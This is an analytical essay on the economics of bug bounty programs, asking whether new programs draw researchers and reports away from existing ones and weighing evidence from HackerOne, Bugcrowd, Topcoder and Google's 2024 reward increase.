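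All these models depend on an assumption about how people use limited time, and a laboratory experiment suggests that the usual assumption is too pessimistic. Kizilyildirim, Korpeoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Solver capacity utilization and allocation on crowdsourcing platforms*, gave participants a limited capacity for effort and varied the number of contests. Participants divided their effort unevenly, although theory predicted an even split, and they made better use of their capacity when they had several contests to work on. As a result, each contest did better than a single contest run alone, even where theory predicted no difference.

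Both findings make dilution less likely. People who favor one target avoid the even split that left the expert with nothing, and people with unused capacity can take up a new target without neglecting the old one. That fits the survey by Akgul and colleagues, in which bug hunters ranked lack of time low. But unused capacity in a laboratory is easier to draw on than a free evening after work, so the effect on real programs may well be smaller.

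### Evidence from coding contests

Topcoder, a platform for software contests, provides some of the best evidence on how people react to rivals. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analyzed 9,661 of its contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. Adding competitors gave everyone less reason to work hard, because their chance of winning fell, but it also made the contest more likely to include someone with an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more when the problem was fairly predictable. For highly uncertain problems, the better chance of an exceptional solution outweighed the loss of effort, and extra competitors improved the overall result.

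If this also holds for security, a program with mostly routine flaws could lose some researchers and get more work from those who stayed. A program whose remaining flaws are obscure would find less after losing researchers. The example with 50 flaws showed a similar pattern, although the smaller crowd helped there by reducing duplicates rather than by increasing effort.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 Topcoder contests that assigned contestants at random, so the best people could not choose the busiest contests. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. The least skilled hardly reacted, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which puts the average prize at $110.

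One explanation, from *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that more entrants raise the score the best rival is likely to reach. A top contestant who still has a good chance of winning must then work harder to stay ahead, but for most others the chance of winning becomes too small to justify the effort.

A new program could therefore harm an old one even if it draws away only middling researchers and every expert stays. The middling researchers who remain may try harder, but the experts may relax because they are less afraid that someone will beat them to a flaw. The old program could then get fewer hard findings. Nobody has tested this on bounty programs, and experts who know that a flaw is worth $30,000 have a strong reason to keep looking anyway.

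A field experiment on Taskcn, a large Chinese crowdsourcing site, supports the idea that able people avoid strong rivals. The experimenters varied the reward and placed an early, high-quality submission in some tasks. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* reports that larger rewards attracted more and better submissions, but the best users were much less likely to enter a task that already had a good solution. Bounty researchers usually can't see what others have reported, so they are less able to avoid strong rivals in this way.

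These studies vary the number or strength of rivals within a contest. Fewer examine what happens when similar tasks are open at the same time, which is closer to the question of dilution. *Is This the Right Time to Post My Task?* (2020) describes Topcoder, where an average of 13 new tasks a day joined about 200 already open. It starts from the reasonable hypothesis that when demand for skilled workers rises, they become less available and tasks are more likely to fail.

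*CrowdSim* (2021) tested a version of this suspicion in a computer simulation of Topcoder. A new task failed in 73 percent of runs when it was 70 percent similar to the other open tasks, and in 23 of 30 runs (77 percent) when it was 80 percent similar. If the first figure also comes from 30 runs, the two results differ by a single run, which is far too little to support a conclusion. The paper reports a lower failure rate at 60 percent similarity, which is consistent with similar tasks competing for the same people. But the simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about how workers behave.

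### Where flaw hunting doesn't fit the theory

The models also differ from bounty work in what the organizer wants. Azmat and Möller's organizers care about the number of entrants or their total effort. That standard overstates the harm to a bounty program because it counts every departure as a loss, even if the person who leaves would have reported only duplicates. Körpeoğlu and colleagues assume that organizers want only the single best solution, which understates the harm. An organizer whose software has 50 flaws wants to find all 50, and keeps benefiting from extra people long after somebody has found the worst one.

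Another difference is that a contest announces its number of prizes, whereas in a bounty program every undiscovered flaw is a possible prize and nobody knows how many there are. By the logic of Azmat and Möller's later paper, a strong researcher should prefer a program where findable flaws outnumber strong rivals. A new program for software that outsiders have never examined could therefore draw experts away from an older one that pays more per flaw. The attraction would fade as researchers claimed the prizes.

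Most bounty programs also differ from contests in having no end date. Chen, Pavlou and colleagues (2021), in *Attracting High-Quality Contestants to Contest in the Context of Crowdsourcing Contest Platform*, found that longer contests attract more people but weaker ones on average, so years of open entry may produce a long list of participants without much skilled attention. But an open-ended program gives experts time to come back. The expert who spent 30 hours on each of two targets can finish both next month if they remember what they learned. In a bounty program, then, splitting their time delays the discovery, and an attacker might find the flaw first. In a red-teaming challenge that closes after four weeks, those 30 hours produce no break, and the results don't show that anyone came close.

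## Do new bounty programs take reports away from existing ones?

Two studies of HackerOne have tried to measure dilution directly, and they disagree. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, by Thomas Maillart and colleagues, estimates that each new program reduces an existing program's reports by about 1.2 a month. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used a larger dataset that included private programs and found no clear loss of reports after correcting for the possibility that reports attract programs. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the first estimate is too large to be a believable measure of dilution alone, and the second study could easily have missed dilution large enough to matter.

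### Why researchers might leave for a new program

Maillart and colleagues start with the incentives of one researcher. They used public HackerOne records to estimate how the chance of finding a k-th bug in the same program falls, and how the researcher's total reward grows:

**chance of a k-th find ∝ k⁻¹·⁸⁵**

**total reward after k finds ∝ k¹·⁴⁰**

**expected payoff ∝ k⁻¹·⁸⁵ × k¹·⁴⁰ = k⁻⁰·⁴⁵**

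Setting each quantity to 1 for the first find gives these values:

| Finds in one program | Chance of getting that far | Total reward | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 25 | 0.35 |

Bounties rise for people who stay, since ten finds pay 25 times as much as one. But the chance of another find shrinks faster than the bounties grow, so by the tenth find the expected payoff has dropped to about a third of its starting value. Maillart and colleagues compare this to the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin game in which each further success is half as likely but pays twice as much.

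Across programs, by contrast, they found that the expected payoff rises slowly. This gives researchers who want to earn money a reason to take the easy bugs at each new program and then move on. Some of the best researchers seem to do something like this. By early 2019, the top ten on Bugcrowd had contributed to an average of 118 programs each, according to Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*.

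The public records show who found bugs, but not how long anyone kept looking. Someone who reported one bug and left for a newer program looks the same in them as someone who searched for months without finding a second. The steep fall in the apparent chance of finding another bug may therefore be partly a result of people switching programs, which is the behavior it is supposed to explain.

### How reports change as a program ages

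New programs get a burst of reports. In *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, Walshe examined 183 HackerOne programs that were at least a year old. In the first five days, reports arrived at about 12.55 times the program's lifetime rate, and the rate took about 120 days to fall below the lifetime average. The average program received 0.429 valid reports a day, so the first five days would bring about 27. Walshe suggests that researchers switch to new programs hoping for easy finds, and that many run automated tools against them.

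What happens after the burst is less clear. Sridhar and Ng compared each program with itself over time and found that it received 0.128 fewer valid reports a month for every month it aged. After a year, that is about 1.5 fewer reports a month, when the median program received only four. They also cite a 2015 study of HackerOne and the Chinese platform Wooyun by Zhao and colleagues, which found that many programs received fewer reports over time.

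But for 93 programs more than three years old, Walshe found an almost constant rate of reports from day 100 to the end of the third year. The two results may be compatible. Sridhar and Ng fitted a straight line to a program's whole life, so a burst followed by a steady rate would look like a gradual decline. Walshe left out the first 100 days, and programs that survive for three years may do better than most. Programs can also add new software for researchers to test, and neither analysis took this into account.

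The number of reports an existing program receives would usually fall in its first months even if no other program opened, so a study of dilution has to separate that fall from any loss of reports to newer programs.

### The estimate of 1.2 lost reports

Maillart and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the number of reports a program received changed with the number of newly launched programs, holding other measured factors fixed. Each new program was associated with 1.235 fewer reports a month at an existing program.

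The estimate uses 1,212 observations, but the paper doesn't list which programs they come from. It describes 35 programs in detail, which would give at most 945 monthly observations over about 27 months. It also mentions 45 other public programs. If the regression covered all 80, each would contribute 15 months on average, which is plausible for a platform where most programs had opened recently. The estimate therefore probably describes HackerOne's public programs in general, not just the 35.

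They had expected older programs to lose more reports than younger ones, and found the opposite. To test this, they added an interaction term, which lets the loss depend on the program's age:

**change in reports per new program = change for a brand-new program + (monthly adjustment × age in months)**

The first number is negative and the adjustment is positive, so the loss shrinks as a program gets older. The estimated loss reaches zero at about 16 to 22 months. For example, a program that would lose two reports a month to each newcomer at launch would lose one at eight to eleven months. After the loss reaches zero, the equation predicts a gain, but few programs in the 27-month dataset were old enough to test this.

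One possible reason is that young programs have many people looking for easy bugs, who leave when another program launches, while older programs depend more on regulars who know the software. Another is that many older programs already received so few reports, such as one a month, that they couldn't lose 1.2 a month.

The size of the estimate is harder to accept. HackerOne received about 400 vulnerability reports a month in 2015, according to figures Walshe takes from Zhao and colleagues, and Walshe and Simpson put the number of programs at 82. That is about five reports per program a month. If each launch took 1.235 reports away from every program, four extra launches in one month would leave the average program with none.

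It would also mean that one launch took about 100 reports a month away from the 80 existing programs combined, a quarter of all reports on the platform. If researchers had just moved to the new program, it should have gained at least that many, because bugs are easier to find in software that nobody has searched. Some launches are that busy. The delivery company Postmates paid for 75 vulnerabilities within a week of opening its program. But a typical launch gets about 27 reports in its first five days and probably receives well under 100 in a month.

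Private programs may explain part of the excess. They don't appear in the public data, but they were opening at the same time and recruiting the same people. Sridhar and Ng report that 79 percent of HackerOne's programs were private when the company last published the figure. If private launches rose and fell with public ones, each public launch in the regression represented nearly five launches, public and private combined, and the loss per launch would be about 0.26 reports instead of 1.235.

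That conversion assumes that the regression counted public launches, which is uncertain. Maillart and colleagues report one launch every 57 days, but adding the interaction term shifts their estimate of the effect of age by an amount that implies an average of around 25 launches a month. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the direction of their result is more informative than its size.

### Does success attract new programs?

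Sridhar and Ng object to the earlier estimate because of reverse causality. Companies may join HackerOne because they see existing programs receiving plenty of useful reports. The number of reports would then affect the number of launches, as well as being affected by it, and an ordinary regression can't separate the two effects.

Good months for reports may attract new programs, which would make launches and reports rise together. An ordinary regression would then make new programs look more helpful or less harmful than they are. Maillart and colleagues still found a negative relationship, so correcting for this reverse causality should make their estimate of the loss larger.

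To correct for it in their own data, Sridhar and Ng used an instrument, which here means a variable that affects the number of launches but has no other connection with reports to existing programs. They chose the number of publicly reported US data breaches over the previous nine months. News of breaches should push company boards to start bounty programs, regardless of what researchers are reporting on HackerOne that month. The method predicts the number of launches from the number of breaches, then checks whether existing programs get fewer reports in months when that prediction is high.

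Their data run from August 2014 to January 2020 and contain more than 3,800 observations, each covering one program in one month. All the programs paid cash bounties, used HackerOne's management service and began as private programs, although some later went public. The three main estimates are:

| Method | Change in monthly reports per new program | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
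| Ordinary regression | −0.038 | 0.01 | −0.06 to −0.02 |
| With the breach instrument | −0.067 | 0.08 | −0.22 to +0.09 |
| With the instrument, comparing each program with itself | −0.148 | 0.16 | −0.46 to +0.17 |

Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its published standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. For the last row, that is −0.148 ± 1.96 × 0.16. Only the ordinary regression shows a statistically significant loss, one that chance alone would rarely produce. The other two intervals include zero.

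The estimated loss grows as the methods get stricter, as one would expect if reverse causality had been hiding some of it, but the uncertainty grows faster. At the low end of the last interval, each new program takes nearly half a report a month from each existing program, so nine launches in the same month would eliminate all four of the median program's reports. At the high end, each new program adds a sixth of a report a month to each existing program. The data are compatible with serious dilution, no dilution or a benefit.

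Sridhar and Ng accurately write that they found no evidence that new programs "dramatically dampen" reports. They also suggest that HackerOne met the growing demand by recruiting more researchers and persuading them to spend more time on the platform. That may be true, but their regression doesn't include the number of researchers or the hours they spent.

They also ran a standard test of whether the ordinary regression needed correcting. The result was significant at the 8 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. The small, significant loss in the first row may therefore be the best of the three estimates, and there is no strong reason to discard it for the two less precise ones.

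The paper's further checks changed how pay and fame were measured and accounted for whether each program was public or private. All eleven estimates in the paper are negative, but this is weaker support for dilution than it sounds, because they come from the same data and would share any error in it. Accounting for public or private status shrank the strictest estimate from −0.148 to −0.035. One check gives −0.111 with a standard error of 0.05, which would be statistically significant, but it isn't marked as significant. The row for program age has the same two numbers, also unmarked, so this looks like a copying mistake.

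HackerOne funded the study and employed Ng, and Sridhar had also worked there. The company earns money from new programs and would like to tell existing customers that these programs don't harm them. Sridhar and Ng state that they were free to publish any findings, and the paper does report the one significant loss. Outsiders could not have obtained the private data without the company's help.

### Problems with the breach instrument

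The instrument works only if breaches affect existing programs solely by causing new ones to open, which is doubtful. A board that reads about breaches might also raise its current program's bounties or let researchers test more of its software, which would bring in more reports and hide dilution. Or it might pay for a security overhaul that leaves researchers less to find, which would look like dilution. Sridhar and Ng considered one such problem, that a flaw in widely used software could both cause breaches and produce reports at HackerOne's customers. They dismissed it, arguing that breaches involving outside software usually result from setup mistakes.

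Another weakness is that the instrument, a nine-month count of breaches, changes slowly, because each month's count covers mostly the same months as the previous one. It therefore mainly picks up gradual changes over five and a half years, when the number of researchers and the kinds of company on HackerOne were also changing.

The study also contains less information about launches than one would expect from its 3,800 observations. Every program faces the same number of new launches in a given month, so 66 months of data provide at most 66 different launch counts. Unless the published standard errors account for this, they understate the uncertainty. The problem is worse for Maillart and colleagues, who had about 27 months of data.

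It is also unclear how well breaches predict launches. Sridhar and Ng write that their regressions "comfortably pass the Wald test", but the value they report jumps from 97 to 2,573 when they compare each program with itself, even though the instrument stays the same. This suggests that the test measured how much the whole regression explains rather than how well breaches predict launches. If breaches predict launches poorly, the corrected estimates could be too high or too low.

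### How much dilution could the study have missed?

Even if every report to a new program would otherwise have gone to an existing one, a rough calculation suggests that each launch could have little effect on any single program. HackerOne had 212 public programs in early 2019. If those were 21 percent of the total, it had about 1,000 programs. If a new program received 50 valid reports in its first month, probably a high estimate, and the loss were spread evenly, each existing program would lose about 0.05 reports.

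A loss of 0.05 is close to the ordinary regression's estimate of 0.038 and well inside both wider intervals. The corrected estimates are therefore too imprecise to distinguish complete displacement, in which new programs add nothing to the total, from no displacement.

A loss of 0.05 reports per launch can add up, because several programs open each month. Walshe and Simpson count 50 new public programs on HackerOne in 2018. If four in five launches were private, there would have been about 20 launches a month in total. An existing program would then lose about one report a month, a quarter of the median program's total. The real loss is probably smaller, since private programs admit fewer people and can't take as many reports.

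A new program is also unlikely to take reports evenly from existing ones, since Wachs found clusters of similar organizations that share researchers. It might take several reports a month from its closest rivals and none from the rest, and the average loss across the platform would then be close to zero. Neither study grouped programs by similarity.

Both regressions could also miss slow changes. Sridhar and Ng count only the programs that opened in the same month as the reports. If a researcher joins a new program in March and neglects an old one until September, the old program loses most of those reports after March, when Sridhar and Ng no longer count the new one.

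Much of that slower loss could end up in their estimate of aging. They compare each program with itself over time, so its age rises in step with the calendar. The decline of 0.128 reports for each month of age therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed steadily on HackerOne, such as the growing number of rival programs. They attribute the decline to bugs becoming harder to find, which is surely part of it, but researchers gradually spreading themselves over more programs would produce the same decline.

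Growth across the whole platform is evidence against dilution. According to figures in Walshe, the number of programs rose from 82 to 212 between 2015 and early 2019, while monthly reports rose from about 400 to more than 2,500. Average monthly reports per program therefore rose from about five to about twelve, so growth in the number of researchers more than offset any dilution on average. However, a few very busy programs pull the average up. The media company Oath alone had received more than 5,000 reports since 2014. Platform totals also can't show whether the older programs would have received even more reports if fewer new ones had opened.

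The two studies' results may also differ because they cover different programs in different years. Maillart and colleagues studied public programs when HackerOne was young. Walshe reports that Zhao and colleagues found only about 75 new researchers joining it each month in 2014 and 2015, so one popular launch could occupy a large part of the active crowd. Sridhar and Ng studied programs that began as private. They suggest that private programs may be better protected against new launches because they have a more stable group of researchers. They could have tested this with their data by estimating the effect of launches separately for public and private programs, but they didn't.

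### Can a program pay to get its researchers back?

If new programs do draw researchers away, an old program may not win back many reports by raising its bounties. Sridhar and Ng estimated that the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in reports for a one percent change in reward, was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program. A 10 percent increase in bounties would therefore bring only 1 to 2 percent more reports.

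Their estimates imply that the median program would have to multiply its average bounty by about 3.5 to 4.4 to gain one valid report a month, so winning back lost reports is expensive. They see the low elasticity as good for small companies, which can attract researchers without paying much. But it also means that a small company can't do much by raising bounties if researchers leave because a newer program is more interesting.

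Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that their elasticity estimate is probably too low because they had no data on how serious each flaw was. Serious flaws earn more but turn up less often, so a program that mainly receives serious reports will have a high average bounty and few reports, which makes high pay look ineffective. Walshe had the same problem in public data, where a program's average bounty explained only about 5 percent of the variation in its number of reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* shows a stronger response from researchers when Google raised its rewards.

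An average elasticity can also understate how strongly the best researchers respond to pay. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about pay, because they want exposure, while the best researchers have other options and respond more to it. If so, a high-paying new program could attract an old program's experts without much changing the number of reports the old program receives each month.

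### Do larger crowds find more bugs per person?

Everything so far concerns what an existing program loses. Maillart and colleagues also have a result that bears on total dilution. Comparing the number of bugs with the number of researchers, they found:

**bugs found ∝ researchers¹·¹⁰**

If the exponent were 1, twice as many researchers would find twice as many bugs. At 1.10, they find about 2.14 times as many, so each researcher in a larger crowd finds slightly more on average.

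If crowd size causes the difference, splitting a crowd reduces the total found. Half the crowd would find 0.5¹·¹⁰, or about 47 percent, of what the whole crowd would find. Splitting the crowd evenly between two similar targets would therefore reduce the total by about 7 percent, and splitting it among ten would reduce it by about 21 percent.

This contradicts the example with overlapping searches, where doubling the crowd from ten to twenty people increased the flaws found by only about a third. Real bug hunters report many duplicates, so it would be surprising if they avoided diminishing returns so completely.

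The exponent probably reflects differences between programs more than the effect of adding people. A program with a lot of varied software attracts more researchers and has more bugs for them to find. A generous or well-run program may attract a bigger crowd and get more work from each person. Neither effect means that a thousand extra people examining a company's small website would find more bugs per researcher.

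HackerOne's published data may also push the exponent toward 1. The researcher counts on its public pages include only people a program has thanked, which leaves out those who looked and found nothing. If the 1.10 comes from such a count, every researcher counted has found at least one bug, so the number of bugs has to rise with the number of researchers. The age of a program could explain why the exponent is above 1. As a program gets older, newcomers add to the count of researchers while regulars keep adding bugs, so bugs per researcher can grow even if a larger crowd doesn't help anyone find more.

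To measure the effect of splitting a crowd, researchers would have to compare larger and smaller groups examining the same software, including people who find nothing. The 7 percent is only what the published exponent would imply, and the true change in the total could easily be a gain.

### What later studies have added

Nobody appears to have used more recent data to repeat either estimate of the effect of new programs. Walshe set out to recheck the findings of Zhao and colleagues with several more years of HackerOne records. Walshe's work covers program age, pay and platform growth, but it doesn't test whether launches reduce reports to other programs.

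Maillart and colleagues, like Sridhar and Ng, measured whether new programs draw reports away from existing ones, not whether they draw away skilled attention. Data on severity would have helped to measure skilled attention, and Sridhar and Ng list the lack of such data among their study's main limitations.

Tracking individual researchers would reveal more than comparing monthly totals. HackerOne's public activity feed shows a username and a time for each report it lists, and sometimes the severity and the bounty. With enough of these records, someone could check whether people who start reporting to a new program stop reporting to their old ones, and whether the serious reports stop first. However, the feed would not show most moves to private programs.

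## What happens when pay or the number of researchers changes suddenly?

In the HackerOne studies, programs, researchers and pay all changed slowly over the same years. The effects of any one of them are easier to see when it changes suddenly. Google roughly tripled its top rewards in July 2024. Many new researchers joined Bugcrowd in the spring of 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. And 86 private Bugcrowd programs opened to everyone at various times up to 2021. Each of these events shows what a program gains when more researchers, or more skilled ones, turn their attention to it, though none was the launch of a rival program.

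### Google raises its rewards

Google's main bounty program covers flaws in the company's own online services, and its rewards had barely changed since 2013. In July 2024 the company raised the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least important services largely unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study by Google researchers, compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July. The researchers knew of no major change in rewards at competing programs during that time, and AI tools for finding bugs were not yet popular.

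Google's reviewers give each bug a tier, for how sensitive the affected service is, and a severity, for how damaging the attack would be. They also mark exceptionally good reports as high merit. The elasticities in this table are based on the average reward Google actually paid, not the posted maximum:

| Kind of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
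|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |

The top-tier rates amount to six bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The interval is very wide because, with so few bugs before the increase, one or two more would have changed the elasticity a great deal. The monthly number of high- or critical-severity bugs also rose by 5.6, but their elasticity was only 0.26, not much above that of bugs in general.

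Google also redrew its categories of service when it raised the rewards. The first column of the old reward table covered applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, and the new table adds any flaw with global impact to that column. If reviewers began putting bugs in the top tier that they once would have put lower, relabeling accounts for some of the tenfold rise. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because high-merit reports nearly quadrupled and that label doesn't depend on the tier.

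The rise in total bugs, 13 a month or 37 percent, is less certain. When the Google team estimated the jump at July 2024 itself, the result was about the same, but the interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6. In October 2024 Google also started a separate bounty program for its cloud products, with similarly high rewards. Cloud bugs had made up roughly 40 percent of the total, and without them the overall rise disappears, although top-tier and high-merit bugs still increase. The extra bugs overall may therefore be due as much to publicity for the cloud program as to higher pay.

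Google's monthly spending, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of around $11,500 for each additional bug. That would be poor value if the additional bugs were ordinary.

### Whose attention did Google gain?

The Google team counted anyone who had reported to the program before the increase as a veteran. Veterans found fewer bugs in total afterward, as expected given that some people always stop reporting, but they were the main source of the additional high-value bugs. First-time reporters found a larger share of all bugs than first-time reporters had in the previous six months or in the second half of 2023. Their number hadn't gone up, but a few of them were very productive.

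Some of the veterans' effort seems to have come from other targets in the same program. Bugs in ordinary Google applications fell from about 29 percent of the total to 14 percent, or from roughly ten a month to seven, even though many rewards for those applications had also risen. If the labels are comparable, this is per-target dilution inside one company, as researchers shifted attention from ordinary applications to the most sensitive services.

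Two other Google programs, one for ways of abusing its products and one for its open-source software, kept their old reward tables. Their combined findings rose slightly, from 14.9 bugs a month to 16.5, and only a handful of people moved between programs. This suggests that higher pay elsewhere at Google didn't draw their researchers away. Google's experts weren't surprised, because the programs cover different kinds of software. The result also fits the clusters Wachs found on HackerOne, where programs mostly shared researchers with similar programs.

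There was clearer evidence of competition for the best researchers. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant to a small group of top researchers in the main program, which, according to the study, drew their attention away from their regular work there. The main analysis leaves out bugs found under grants, so it may understate how much these researchers did for Google that winter.

The productive newcomers are the main reason to suspect that Google drew researchers away from other companies' programs. Few people go from beginner to leading bug hunter within six months, so these newcomers had presumably learned their skills elsewhere. Google's pay had risen relative to that of its large competitors, which gave their researchers a reason to switch.

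But the data contain only reports to Google. A productive newcomer may have left Apple's or Microsoft's program, or may have had a security job and started hunting bugs in the evenings. Some may not have been new, since the records begin in 2018 and anyone who last reported in 2016 would count as a newcomer. Showing that Google's gain was another company's loss would require matching researchers across companies, or finding that serious reports fell elsewhere after July 2024. The Google team knows of no study that measures how readily researchers switch between programs.

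The evidence from 2025 is also inconclusive. Several other companies, including OpenAI and Apple, raised their rewards that year, and top-tier and high-merit reports to Google's main program tapered off in the later months. Researchers may again have moved toward higher pay. But the best bugs may also have become harder to find after so many people had looked for them, and AI tools were changing the work by then.

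### Why HackerOne's researchers seemed indifferent to pay

The elasticity of 7 isn't directly comparable to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Sridhar and Ng estimated on HackerOne, because their estimate covers valid reports of every kind. The matching figure for Google is 0.21, so the two companies' researchers responded to pay about equally weakly when all valid reports are counted.

Top-tier bugs are so rare that the average barely reflects their increase. Their tenfold increase added three bugs a month to a total of 35, or about 8 percent. Google's average reward also rose partly because researchers submitted higher-paying bugs, which makes the response to pay look weaker than it was. If top-tier bugs had kept their old share of the total, the average reward would have risen by about 124 percent instead of 177, and the overall elasticity would have been about 0.3.

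The Google team explains the difference by dividing researchers into two kinds. Incidental researchers find a bug while using a product or hunting for fun, and report it if the reward makes writing it up worthwhile. They are the majority, and tripling the reward hardly affects them. Professionals depend on the income and go where they can earn the most for their time. The team inferred this from the data and didn't ask anyone about their motives, but HackerOne's program managers had described their own researchers in much the same way.

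The same arithmetic makes dilution hard to detect. Suppose a rival program drew away the researchers who found Google's additional top-tier bugs. The monthly count would fall only from 48 to 45, and anyone watching the total would attribute the drop to chance, but nine-tenths of the most valuable findings would be gone. The HackerOne regressions counted reports of every severity equally, so a loss like this would barely have shown up in them.

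### A rush of new researchers

Early in the pandemic, many people lost their jobs or had to take leave, and some of them tried bug hunting. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced Bug Bounty* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compares March to May 2020 on Bugcrowd with the same months in other years. There were 72 percent more active researchers than in 2019, and submissions rose from 21,157 to 53,098.

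Most of the extra work produced duplicates. Valid reports rose from 9,525 to 25,864, but the number of distinct flaws rose only from 3,444 to 4,232. Duplicates therefore rose from about 6,100 to 21,600, and the share of valid reports that earned a reward fell from 36 percent to 16 percent.

Lost jobs may explain only part of the increase. Submissions rose by more than 22,000 from India and more than 7,000 from Turkey, together 93 percent of the increase. The pandemic also put people out of work in many other countries that sent few additional reports, so something more local, such as a popular training course, may have contributed.

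Zrahia and colleagues describe the growth in programs as modest compared with the growth in researchers. Their own tables show that this was true only of public programs:

| | Public, 2019 | Public, 2020 | Private, 2019 | Private, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active programs | 118 | 131 | 271 | 517 |
| Valid reports | 5,417 | 17,429 | 4,108 | 8,435 |
| Distinct flaws | 1,109 | 1,145 | 2,335 | 3,087 |
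| Distinct flaws as a share of valid reports | 20% | 7% | 57% | 37% |

The private figures for reports and flaws are the platform's totals minus the public ones. The number of active programs, public and private combined, rose by 67 percent, almost as much as the number of researchers. The rush itself may have caused part of that growth, because a program counts as active only if it received a report. But most newcomers had no invitations to private programs, so they crowded into 131 public ones, where valid reports more than tripled and distinct flaws rose by 3 percent.

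Across all of Bugcrowd, 72 percent more researchers found 23 percent more flaws. This is hard to reconcile with the claim from HackerOne's early data that larger crowds find more bugs per person. Fitting the same kind of curve to the Bugcrowd numbers gives an exponent of about 0.4, well below the 1.10 from HackerOne's data. The comparison is a little unfair, since the additional researchers were mostly beginners.

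When the crowd shrank again, valid reports fell by 61 percent between the springs of 2020 and 2021, but distinct flaws fell by only 10 percent. More programs were active by then, which limited the decline. Even so, a platform seems able to lose most of its valid reports without finding many fewer distinct flaws, if the people who leave are the ones who arrived last.

Crowding was also worse in programs that don't pay money. Nearly half of Bugcrowd's programs award only points, which beginners collect in the hope of being invited to private programs. The share of valid reports that were the first to identify a bug fell by 70 percent in points-only programs and by 30 percent in programs that pay, so a typical paying customer saw much less crowding than the headline figures suggest.

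### Would more programs have found more flaws?

Zrahia and colleagues conclude that Bugcrowd missed an opportunity because its crowd was too concentrated, which is the opposite of total dilution. If companies had opened enough programs to keep the rewarded share of valid reports at its usual 36 to 37 percent, the 25,864 valid reports would have contained about 9,400 distinct flaws, more than twice the actual number.

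The direction of this argument is convincing. Most of the additional researchers were rediscovering known flaws in public programs, and some of them could very likely have found new flaws in software that nobody had searched. The assumption about the number of valid reports may even be cautious, because flaws are easier to find in such software.

The size of the gain is more doubtful, and the private programs offer a rough check. Their number nearly doubled, and each received about as many valid reports as before, an average of 16 compared with 15. If new programs were enough to keep duplicates down, the share of distinct flaws should have held steady, but it fell from 57 percent to 37. Perhaps the new programs covered less software, or researchers all looked for the same easy flaws in them. Either way, the growth in private programs didn't prevent duplication within them.

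In the spring of 2020, an average private program yielded six distinct flaws and an average public one almost nine. At those rates, finding the missing 5,200 flaws would have taken roughly 600 to 900 more active programs on top of the existing 648, even if the existing ones had kept finding as many flaws as they did. Companies could hardly have set up that many in three months. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, the same team suggests that so few programs may have opened because starting one takes time.

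The longer record on Bugcrowd looks less favorable to individual programs:

| March to May | Active programs | Distinct flaws | Distinct flaws per active program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 275 | 2,857 | 10.4 |
| 2019 | 389 | 3,444 | 8.9 |
| 2020 | 648 | 4,232 | 6.5 |
| 2021 | 825 | 3,821 | 4.6 |

The number of programs tripled in three years, while the number of distinct flaws grew by a third. The average number of distinct flaws per program therefore fell by more than half, as we would expect if adding programs diluted the attention each one got. On HackerOne, by contrast, average reports per program rose between 2015 and early 2019, though that count includes duplicates.

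Other causes could produce the same decline. More of the later programs were private, and some may have invited only a few people or covered only a small piece of software. Some had been open for only a few weeks at the time of the count. In the older programs, easy flaws had run out. Separating these causes from dilution would require following the same programs from year to year, which the published tables don't allow. The tables show that the platform's total rose until the pandemic crowd left, which is evidence against complete dilution in those years.

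### Could the newcomers find hard flaws?

More programs would have helped mainly with flaws that beginners can find. The published tables don't break down distinct flaws by severity, but researchers' results by joining year give some idea of what the newcomers could do. Only 7 percent of the valid reports that 2020's newcomers sent that year were the first to report a flaw. For researchers who had joined in 2017, the share was 48 percent, up from 43 percent in 2019.

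So the most experienced group became slightly more successful in the most crowded year on record. If beginners had been finding the same flaws as veterans, beginners would have reported more of them first, and veterans would have been less successful. More likely, veterans worked in private programs, or on flaws that beginners couldn't find, while beginners mostly competed with one another.

Bugcrowd announced a 65 percent increase in the discovery of high-risk vulnerabilities in 2020, but this doesn't prove that the larger crowd found hard flaws too. The number of active programs on the platform rose by 95 percent over the full year, from 670 to 1,306, so high-risk discoveries per program probably fell. The company's figure also doesn't separate newcomers' findings from veterans', and Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in praising the crowd because it sells access to it.

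Beginners can become experts, but few stay long enough. The people who joined in 2017 were the first to report the bug in 29 percent of their valid reports that year, and in 48 percent three years later. Some of them learned, and the weaker ones presumably quit. Between 71 and 76 percent of each year's newcomers were gone by the following year, and about a third of the rest left the year after, so some 16 to 20 out of 100 were still active two years after joining. Newcomers who joined during the pandemic sent 89 percent fewer reports in the spring of 2021 than in their first spring, compared with drops of 43 to 62 percent for earlier groups.

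The beginners a new program brings to a platform therefore do little, at least at first, to replace the experts it draws from older programs. Any help would come a couple of years later, from the minority of beginners who stay.

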